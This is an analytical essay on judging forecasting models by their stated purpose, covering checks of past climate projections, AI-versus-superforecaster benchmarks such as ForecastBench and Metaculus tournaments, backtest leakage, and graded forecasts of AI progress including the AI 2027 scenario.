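Someone who says a model "was never meant for that" may be answering any of three questions. The first is whether the builders delivered what they promised (*the brief*). The second is whether the model's success so far is a good reason to trust it on the next question of the same kind (*the next case*). The third is whether somebody may rely on the model for a different kind of question (*the new use*).

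A model can fail on questions it wasn't built for and still fulfil its brief. If the frost model meets the criterion the grower agreed to, its builders have done their job, however bad its rain forecasts are. The thesis is right about this, and it matters when people decide whether to pay a contractor or blame a scientist.

Whether a failure on a question outside a model's purpose counts against the model depends on why it failed. Suppose a grower's frost model is bad at forecasting fog. If it calculates both from the same estimate of humidity, the fog failures may reveal a faulty mechanism that will eventually spoil the frost forecasts too. If the fog forecasts failed because a broken weather station supplied bad readings, the mechanism may be fine, but any frost forecast that uses the same readings is suspect. If a separate program produces the fog forecasts from separate data, their failure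 is not evidence about the frost forecasts.

Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the grower thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the humidity calculation is sound. Suppose also that a model with a sound calculation passes a monthly test, on either fog or frost, 90 percent of the time, and one with a faulty calculation passes 30 percent of the time. Before any results arrive, the model has a 78 percent chance of passing next month's frost test. If it then fails a fog test, the chance that the calculation is sound falls to 36 percent, and the chance of passing the frost test falls to 52 percent. If the fog and frost forecasts had nothing in common, the chance of passing the frost test would have stayed at 78 percent.

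A long record of passed tests can outweigh a failure like this, but only if those tests could have exposed the fault. If the model had already passed ten such monthly frost tests, one fog failure would hardly change the grower's confidence. But suppose a bad humidity calculation spoils frost forecasts only in damp months, and all ten months were dry. Then the ten passes are no evidence about the humidity calculation, and the grower's confidence for a damp month is back at 52 percent.

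Climate science has examples of both shared inputs and shared mechanisms. Fyfe, Kharin and colleagues (2021), in *Significant impact of forcing uncertainty in a large ensemble*, found that apparently small differences in the assumed effect of man-made airborne particles significantly changed one climate model's simulations, so an error in that input could affect many of the model's answers at once. The tropical Pacific provides an example of a shared mechanism. Most simulations get the pattern of warming there wrong, according to Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, and that error probably also contributes to a mismatch between simulated and observed storm tracks in the southern hemisphere, thousands of kilometres away.

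Simpson and colleagues list biased observations and flawed methods of comparison among the possible causes of a mismatch, so an apparent failure may also not be due to the model. For example, earlier studies had suggested that cold winter extremes were becoming more common in the northern hemisphere, contrary to the models. When researchers allowed for changes in the locations and times of measurements, the observations showed a decline in these extremes, as the models did.

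Anyone who wants to rely on a model for a new use has to show that it works for that use. Friedman himself pointed out that a theory may correctly predict when firms will adopt a certain pricing system without being able to predict whether a court would find evidence of a conspiracy in their letters. Past success is evidence for the new use only to the extent that the two uses share mechanisms and inputs, so a new user should look early for failures on neighbouring questions.

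### Checking old climate projections

A projection of global warming combines a guess about *forcing* with a claim about how much the climate warms in response to a given amount of it. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. It depends largely on future emissions, and so on economics and politics.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each one with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended if that was earlier. First they graded the projections as published, by how fast temperatures rose. Then they separated out the response to forcing by calculating

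$$\text{implied response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

for both the projections and the real world. Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is the warming that such a doubling would produce over a similar period. A projection counted as consistent if the 95 percent confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

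| | As published | Response separated from forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observations | 10 | 14 |
| Too high | 4 | 2 |
| Too low | 3 | 1 |

Under the second method, five projections that had failed now passed, and one that had passed, a 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell, now failed. As published, Mitchell's projection had one of the best skill scores, 0.91 out of 1. But it assumed too little forcing, because it included only carbon dioxide, and it responded too strongly to that forcing, probably because it ignored the time that oceans take to warm up. These errors cancelled, and when the response was judged alone, the skill score fell to 0.41. The projection would have been good enough for forecasting global temperature up to 2000, but it gave little reason to trust the same model when the errors no longer cancelled.

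The most famous of the 17 is Scenario B from a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. Hansen's team called it "perhaps the most plausible" of their three scenarios. It projected about 54 percent too much warming, and its forcing grew 27 percent faster than the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the model's response to forcing was about 21 percent too strong, which was within the range of uncertainty. The scenario therefore passed the second test, but wrong guesses about emissions explain only about half of its error.

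Average skill was 0.69 by both methods, so separating the response changed which projections scored well but not the average score. The scores also used a baseline of "no change", which is easy to beat, though it was a more plausible forecast in the 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, took the results as grounds for more confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". McKitrick (2020), an economist who has long criticized the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), drew nearly the opposite lesson. He objects that the records are short and that the upward drift in forcing makes the usual calculation look too precise. When he applied a more cautious method to the later projections, the models still did not differ significantly from the observations,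 but the range for the real climate's response was so wide that it included zero. If he is right, 14 passes out of 17 is weak evidence for the models, though it isn't evidence against them. He admits that his method discards much of the information in the data, so it may understate what the records can show. Still, a projection can pass a test like this because there is too little data to show that it is wrong.

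McKitrick also objects that the emissions guesses were themselves a failure, since the IPCC overstated future greenhouse gas concentrations for decades. That is a fair complaint from anyone who used the published figures to plan for the temperature in 2017, and the right count for them is 10 out of 17. Someone who will put a new emissions scenario into a model needs to know how well such models respond to forcing, so they should use the count of 14 out of 17. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* shows a selection of the projections against both time and forcing, so readers can use the comparison that matches their question.

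Simpson and colleagues reviewed the evidence on 27 features of the climate and classed 10 as successes for climate models, 7 as partial successes, 6 as discrepancies and 4 as uncertain. These totals don't show whether the models are ready for a particular use. The global average temperature was a success, but extra summer warming in western and central Europe was a discrepancy, so a French health ministry planning for heatwaves can't rely on the global result. The decline of Arctic sea ice was only a partial success. In an earlier generation of models, only simulations in which the whole planet warmed too much lost enough ice.

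### When the purpose shrinks after a miss

It is legitimate to judge a model's response separately from its inputs, but doing so closely resembles a common excuse. Suppose a consultancy forecasts that a new port will handle 5 million containers a year, and it handles 3 million. The consultants say they meant only to model how traffic responds to trade, and trade was weaker than expected. If their report stated the trade growth they assumed, anyone can rerun the model with the real figure. A result of 3 million would support the excuse, while 4 million would mean that weak trade explains only half the miss. If the report didn't state the assumption, nobody can check the excuse, and the port's owners have no reason to accept it.

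Hausfather and colleagues chose their method after the outcomes were known, and one of them works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's projections, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect the same kind of excuse. Several features of the study make that less likely. They included early papers only if those papers had stated their assumptions about future carbon dioxide, so the modellers could not revise the assumptions later. They applied the same correction to all the projections, including those that had already passed, and it made some of them perform worse. They also reported the uncorrected results alongside the corrected ones.

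Friedman's essay offers less protection against excuses made after a theory fails. He wrote that economists would "doubtless" have recognized before the event that cigarette companies would not behave like perfect competitors under wartime price controls. He may have been right, but he cited nobody who had said so at the time. Without such a record, a theory's defenders can respond to every failure by saying that the theory was never meant to explain that case, and then nothing can count against it.

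The safeguard is a purpose statement, written before the outcomes are known, that names the conditions of use and the assumed inputs. After a miss, the original criterion stays on record as failed. The builders may still propose a narrower purpose, but they must present it as a new claim and test it on new outcomes. When nobody can tell whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term changes to within a set margin, Parker recommends narrowing the purpose to showing what might happen, because adequacy for that is easier to establish. This is honest as long as users know they are getting a weaker product. Forecasts of AI progress, such as the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, need the same kind of record because they also combine guesses about inputs with claims about what those inputs will produce.

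Even when builders have to write down a model's purpose, they can choose one so narrow that the model can hardly fail. Only the user can prevent that, by comparing the stated purpose with the decision and rejecting the model if its purpose covers less than the decision requires.

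## Testing whether skill carries over to new kinds of question

Buyers of AI forecasts find that comparison hard to make, because a program built on a language model will give a probability for almost anything. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked two commercial programs whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7 percent, the other gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster (someone with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments) gave 5 to 10 percent. The three estimates may agree because they are right or because they rest on the same evidence, and nobody can check until 2040. Until then, a buyer has only the programs' records on questions that resolved quickly, and has to judge how far those records carry over to long-range questions.

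### How ForecastBench works

Much of the public record comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe its design in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks, the institute issues 500 yes/no questions about future events. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from templates and public data series. One example was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a coming 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are *market questions*, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One example was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of September 2025. The two halves count equally toward the final score.

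AI systems join at different times and answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour those that got easier questions. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. For a market question on the main leaderboard, it subtracts the market's squared error on the day the forecasts were due. For a dataset question, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from all forecasters' scores while allowing for how good each forecaster is.

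In March 2026, the institute also changed the scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argued that hardly anyone can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. They proposed the *Brier Index*:

$$\text{Brier Index} = (1 - \sqrt{B}) \times 100\%$$

where *B* is the average Brier score. A perfect record scores 100 percent, and answering "50 percent" every time scores 50. At the launch, superforecasters had 70.6 percent and the best AI systems 67.9. These are not shares of questions answered correctly. Someone who gives 51 percent to everything that happens and 49 percent to everything that doesn't is on the right side every time, but has an index of only 51.

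Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after readers objected. For a single question, the index depends only on the absolute error, which rewards exaggerated confidence. The institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the index gives the same ranking as the average Brier score, and over hundreds of questions the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears.

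*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates the superforecasters' index on market questions step by step. On the 57 market questions that have resolved from their round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the markets had 0.1003, so the adjusted score is −0.0173. The institute then adds the markets' average error over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, to get 0.0596, or an index of 75.6. In April, when the pool was easier, the same forecasts had an index of 80.3. Readers can compare two forecasters' indexes from the same day, but indexes from April and August aren't directly comparable.

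### The parity result of July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several language models. Its *p*-value was 0.41, which means that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41 percent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had *p*-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

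This is strong evidence that the large human lead of earlier years is gone, at least on these questions. It is weaker evidence that the two sides are equal, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. A buyer who needs a program "as good as superforecasters" should decide beforehand how large a shortfall to accept, then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

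The comparison uses little human data. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions counted by August 2026. Since the two halves have equal weight, each market question counts about nine times as much as each dataset question. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the newest AI systems answered none of the same questions. The comparison therefore depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. The institute also warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time.

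On market questions, the people and many of the AI systems had a market price from ten days before the deadline. GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Dominus calculated that submitting this price unchanged would have earned an index of 70.9 in August 2026, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored about 6 and 5 points above 70.9. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the price from the day of the deadline. These two came closest to beating it, but no entry was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of comparisons.

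The institute's simple test models, which can't search the news, typically had an index of 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it, so their skill on market questions hardly carried over to the same questions without a price. A buyer whose questions have no market should look for results from systems that could do their own research but had no market price.

### Good Judgment's objections

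Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament, sells forecasts by human superforecasters. It loses business if buyers decide that AI is as good, but its objections still deserve an answer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and subjects with plenty of data, where AI has an advantage, while many longer-range questions that require more judgement are still open. After the July announcement, its *Not So Fast* added that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate records can settle.

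The market prices give this objection some support. Dominus found that half of the market questions were priced within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100, so traders considered them nearly settled.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas its own forecasters discuss questions and revise their answers. This objection is fair for someone choosing between an AI program and a team. But the benchmark's human figure is already the median of many people's forecasts, and such a median is usually more accurate than a typical member of the group.

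The institute had conceded part of the argument in its July announcement. It wrote that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, so it considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill. It also wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. Good Judgment replied that another round like the last would only "reset the clock". New human forecasts would make the comparison current, but they wouldn't show what a team can do unless the format also changes.

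### Why live tournaments give different results

The forecasting site Metaculus tests AI against people who are forecasting at the same time. In the spring 2026 round of its FutureEval series, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these, chosen more or less at random. Metaculus selected the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that no bot would be selected for good luck on the shared ones. It then combined the ten bots' forecasts into a team forecast, and did the same with the professionals' forecasts.

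For a yes/no event that happens, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. The bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. This means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 1 percent less probability than the professionals did, with an interval from about 5 percent less to 2 percent more. In the previous comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, they had given it about 18 percent less. Good Judgment's reply in July cited the professionals' "large margin" over AI, a description that fits the 2025 results much better than those of spring 2026.

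The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen. Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. At a similar stage of the summer Cup, Alexander found that only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and that one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th.

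| | ForecastBench, July 2026 | FutureEval, spring 2026 | Metaculus Cup, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI side | Single systems | Team of ten bots | Single bots |
| Human side | Median of superforecasters from 2024 | Team of ten professionals | Open entry, ranked one by one |
| Shared questions | None for the newest systems | 99 | About 50 |
| Result | No significant difference | Professionals slightly ahead, not significant | People first and second, AI third |

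These results are compatible, since each comparison is too imprecise to rule out a small lead for either side. The comparisons also measure different things. In FutureEval, the bots did well as a team, but nine of the ten professionals each outscored every bot. The individual scores are more relevant to someone buying one program. ForecastBench has only yes/no questions, while FutureEval also has numerical and multiple-choice questions. There, the bot team trailed by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and 5.0 on multiple choice, but led by 3.5 on numerical ones. With only 27 numerical and 9 multiple-choice questions, these differences could easily be luck, but they are still relevant to a buyer who needs numerical forecasts.

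### Conditional questions

Alexander reports in another Astral Codex Ten post that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") around mid-2025, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. Alexander gives no figures, and the models of that time are now far out of date. But the specialists he consulted in 2026 still thought AI was worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters, though they expected it to improve gradually. The institute was preparing a new experiment.

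Testing conditional forecasts takes many questions because graders can score a forecast only if its condition comes true. In the earlier calculation, a tester needed about 150 questions to tell a 5 percent frequency from a 10 percent one. If each condition has a 10 percent chance of happening, the tester needs about 1,500 conditional questions to get 150 that can be scored.

### Causal questions and replayable games

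The mayor in the earlier example could not learn the effect of closing the schools from a conditional forecast, even an accurate one. Alexander describes the same problem for a voter who wants to know whether electing the Democrats would hurt the economy, since an already weak economy may be the reason they win.

One remedy is to add conditions, such as the state of the economy before the election, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI program. The method works only if the list includes everything important that affects both the election and the economy. Alexander knew of no study of how well it works.

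In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, limits its causal forecasts to decisions that one person will make soon and can't easily reverse. It also requires the forecaster to have the full context. This requirement is sensible because a forecaster who already knows what the decider knows learns little else about the world from hearing which option the decider chose.

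Researchers can rerun a computer game to see who was right, which they can't do with an election. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. They stopped each game at turn 60, gave AI models a written report on the world, and asked for forecasts about turns 90 to 270. For a causal question, they copied the saved game, changed one thing, and let the altered game continue. In one experiment they changed a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they gave a civilization 500 gold. They then scored the forecasts against what happened in the altered game.

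In both experiments, telling the nine models about the change moved each model's forecasts closer, on average, to the altered game's outcome. In a further check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the change to a republic. Lee and colleagues infer that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". Taken at face value, though, it responded badly, because 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering "50 percent" every time.

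Lee and colleagues call these experiments demonstrations. They scored forecasts against a single continuation of each altered game, so luck affected the outcome. They suggest replaying the same starting position many times to see how often an event happens with and without the change. Even then, good results in Freeciv would be only partial evidence about real decisions. Across 30 models, the correlation between rankings on the game's yes/no questions and on ForecastBench's dataset questions was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, but only 0.17 for forecasts 150 turns ahead.

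### Long-range questions

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used the same game to ask 28 models for ranges of values, such as how much gold a civilization would have. At 30 turns ahead, models with better results on standard AI tests also made better forecasts, with a correlation of 0.67. At 210 turns ahead, the correlation was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse. They still did better on yes/no questions about the same games, so testing only with yes/no questions can miss this failure.

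To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the trend. More capable models made worse forecasts here too (a correlation of −0.62). When growth was linear before a similar fall, more capable models did better (0.61). The more capable models detected exponential growth sooner, and set the top of their forecast range too high when they allowed for it to continue.

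A yes/no question can miss this error because it tests only one threshold. Suppose two models each give a 30 percent chance of more than 1,000 cases, but one has a 90th percentile of 5,000 and the other has a 90th percentile of 5 million. They get the same Brier score on that question, but a hospital that plans for the 90th percentile would find the second forecast useless.

The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation. But Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because the trend had broken. Grading only such cases penalizes anyone who rightly gave continued growth some chance, which is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse. Their measles data are more convincing because they include every suitable season in American states from 1928 to 1962, a total of 1,339 series. The correlation in those data was 0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at twenty weeks.

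The wording of the question also mattered. In a slightly smaller set of models, adding one sentence to say that the numbers described a communicable disease shrank the twenty-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. But naming the subject didn't help with hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, its reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilize them, but its forecast still followed the trend and was too high by a factor of about seven million. These results show that a good short-range record does not guarantee good long-range forecasts, although the experiments mostly limited how much the models could reason, and stronger systems have appeared since.

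Evidence over decades is scarcer still. The one encouraging result Alexander mentions comes from a study of 25-year forecasts, but people made those forecasts, so the study doesn't directly measure AI's skill. Researchers could grade the forecasts fairly because the forecasters had no way of knowing what would happen, whereas a recent AI model's training data covers much of what has happened since.

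### How backtests leak answers

In a *backtest*, testers ask an AI system to forecast events whose outcomes the testers already know. Backtests give results in hours instead of years, but their main problem is that the answers can leak to the system, which can happen in two ways.

First, a model may have learned the answers in training. Its developer may state a cutoff date for the training data, but the date is often an estimate, and later rounds of training can add newer facts. Instructing the model to ignore what it has learned is not enough. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, cites an experiment that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when models had to act as if they had not seen the answers.

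The second is through search. A search engine may give an article the wrong date, or an old page may contain a later update. Even rare leaks matter when scores are close. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. According to the Metaculus review, it scored 0.108 on two past rounds, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster, and leaks affected 1.65 percent of its search results. If the system were no better than the superforecasters, perfect answers to 2.7 percent of the questions would account for the whole gap. One question can involve many searches, so leaks in 1.65 percent of results could affect a larger share of questions. The margin is too small to rule out that leaks produced the result, though these figures don't show that they did.

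Testers can keep a system from finding the answer online by giving it only web pages saved when the question was written. To keep answers out of the training data for a test spanning 25 years, someone would have to train a capable model only on text from before that period. Questions about the future avoid both problems, but testers have to wait for the outcomes, so live tests contain many short-range questions.

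### A test for each kind of question

Buyers should therefore begin with a list of the kinds of question they will ask. Questions can differ in subject, in horizon, in whether the answer is a probability or a range, and in whether a market price is available. The subject matters because, as *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found for several families of language models, forecasting ability depends on what people ask (forecasts about AI itself have an especially poor record). An invented food-aid agency might draw up this plan:

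| What the agency needs to know | Test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a border will close within 90 days | 150 new questions from several regions, with Brier scores | The agency's own analysts |
| The 90th percentile of maize prices a year ahead | New forecasts for many markets over several years, with a quantile score | Past price changes over a year |
| How much early deliveries would reduce hunger | Forecasts of results from trials that assign districts at random, made before the trials end | The average effect in earlier trials |

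The agency should draw each sample from questions its staff have asked, because questions that are easy to generate may be easier to answer. It should also record the program's version, its search tools and the exact instructions. FutureEval let bot makers change their bots during the season, which is reasonable in a competition, but a buyer needs to know which version earned the score.

The agency should report a separate result for each kind of question, with its own baseline and margin of error. Suppose a program has a skill of 0.40 on 80 short-range questions and −0.10 on 20 questions a year ahead. Its average over all 100 is 0.30, even though anyone planning a year ahead would do better with the baseline.

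Some rows will stay empty for years. Freeciv experiments and backtests can reveal faults in the meantime, but the agency should list their results separately and mark the empty rows "untested". If the agency has to make a year-ahead decision before the relevant row is filled, it can use the program to find evidence and suggest possibilities, and choose a plan that would still work if the program's probability were badly wrong.

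## Grading forecasts of AI progress

Buyers who want forecasts about AI itself can check more results, because many questions about AI progress resolve within a year or two. Most of the forecasts that have resolved since 2025 were too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who founded the non-profit 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

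### Forecasts and outcomes

Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. The table combines Todd's figures with those in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and its later *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

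| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task (in skilled-human time) that AI completes 80% of the time | Medians of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
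| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Median expert: 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |

Some of these misses are less precise than they look. The LiveCodeBench Pro score came from only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that each of the best models had solved one of them when the survey ran, and that GPT-5.2 then solved five. Those four extra problems were enough to reach the level the median expert expected five years later.

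The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He credits AI with a first solution in September 2026, and the blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

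Forecasters did better in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers of 421 people who forecast where things would stand at the end of 2025:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
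| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

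The medians were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, though the RE-Bench result comes from one model's attempts at five of the seven problems, and other models might have scored higher. The medians were too high on SWE-bench Verified and more than three times too high on public concern. The largest underestimate was revenue. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not sceptical about AI. Part of the error on revenue came from the survey's outdated starting figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion.

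They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median probabilities were 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering "50 percent" each time, but three decisions by one company are very little evidence of how well they forecast.

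The company leaders look worse on a simple count of hits and misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026 and marked four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90 percent of code by then. The tracker picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its hit rate probably understates how well company leaders forecast in general. A prediction marked as a miss can also come true only months late. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's Claude Code saying in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. That covers only one company, but the delay fits Todd's rule of thumb that what these leaders expected in six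 months usually took six to 18.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives figures for test scores, revenue and computing power on specific dates, so it can be checked against events. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast AI progressed relative to the scenario, using a *pace of progress* multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

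A simple version of the multiplier, for a level that both the scenario and reality have reached, is

$$m = \frac{\text{time the scenario allowed}}{\text{time it really took}}$$

In the scenario, AI companies were worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so this measure gives a multiplier of about one third.

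If progress continues at *m* times the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario places *T* months after publication should arrive after *T*/*m* months. The scenario's "takeoff", from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. The authors' overall value for *m* was 0.65, which moves the start and end of takeoff to 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. They expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for that moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

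The overall figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, far behind the scenario's 85 percent. AI's speed-up of AI research was also behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. "Pace" describes that shortfall poorly because it comes from a mistake about the starting point, not from slow progress afterwards.

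Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The paper averaged within each category first, so that these seven would count as one subject, and got between 58 and 66 percent depending on the details. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. To illustrate the difference, suppose the seven computing predictions all had a multiplier of 1, and four other categories had two predictions each, all at 0.5. The mean would be 0.73 by prediction and 0.60 by category.

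Applied to the real figures, without the adjustment for slower growth, the choice moves the end of the takeoff by about a year:

| Method | Multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category | 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The authors preferred the category figure because they are mostly unsure what a given amount of computing power will achieve, and they can observe AI's abilities directly. This is a good reason for someone trying to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but someone planning power stations would care much more about the seven predictions the authors wanted to count for less.

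The forecast of coding time horizons received two grades because the published graph contained an error. The forecasters' model had produced many possible trajectories in April 2025, and the 80 percent time horizon had since grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory that matched the scenario. The graph rose too fast, and the actual pace was 0.66 times what it showed. Someone deciding whether to trust the model should use 1.04, since the error was in the graph. The 0.66 grade should also stay on the record, because readers who made plans from the graph relied on a forecast that was much too fast.

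The authors judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, but descriptions are harder to grade. They noted that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it, so it earns no credit as a forecast. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who worked on the original timelines, lists striking parallels with real events, such as a model that became good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code. But its author concedes that nobody can measure how many of a story's details were right. Readers who look for parallels will find them, and can more easily overlook the scenario's misses. For example, the scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the authors put the real lead at zero to two months.

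### How the grade changed during 2026

During 2025, the authors pushed back their forecast dates for AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineers. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In April, both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, largely because time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. FutureSearch's forecaster moved from 2032 to 2031. Also in April, an Observer article for business readers reported that progress had reached about two-thirds of the expected pace and that the authors had pushed the likely arrival of human-level AI back to between 2029 and 2032.

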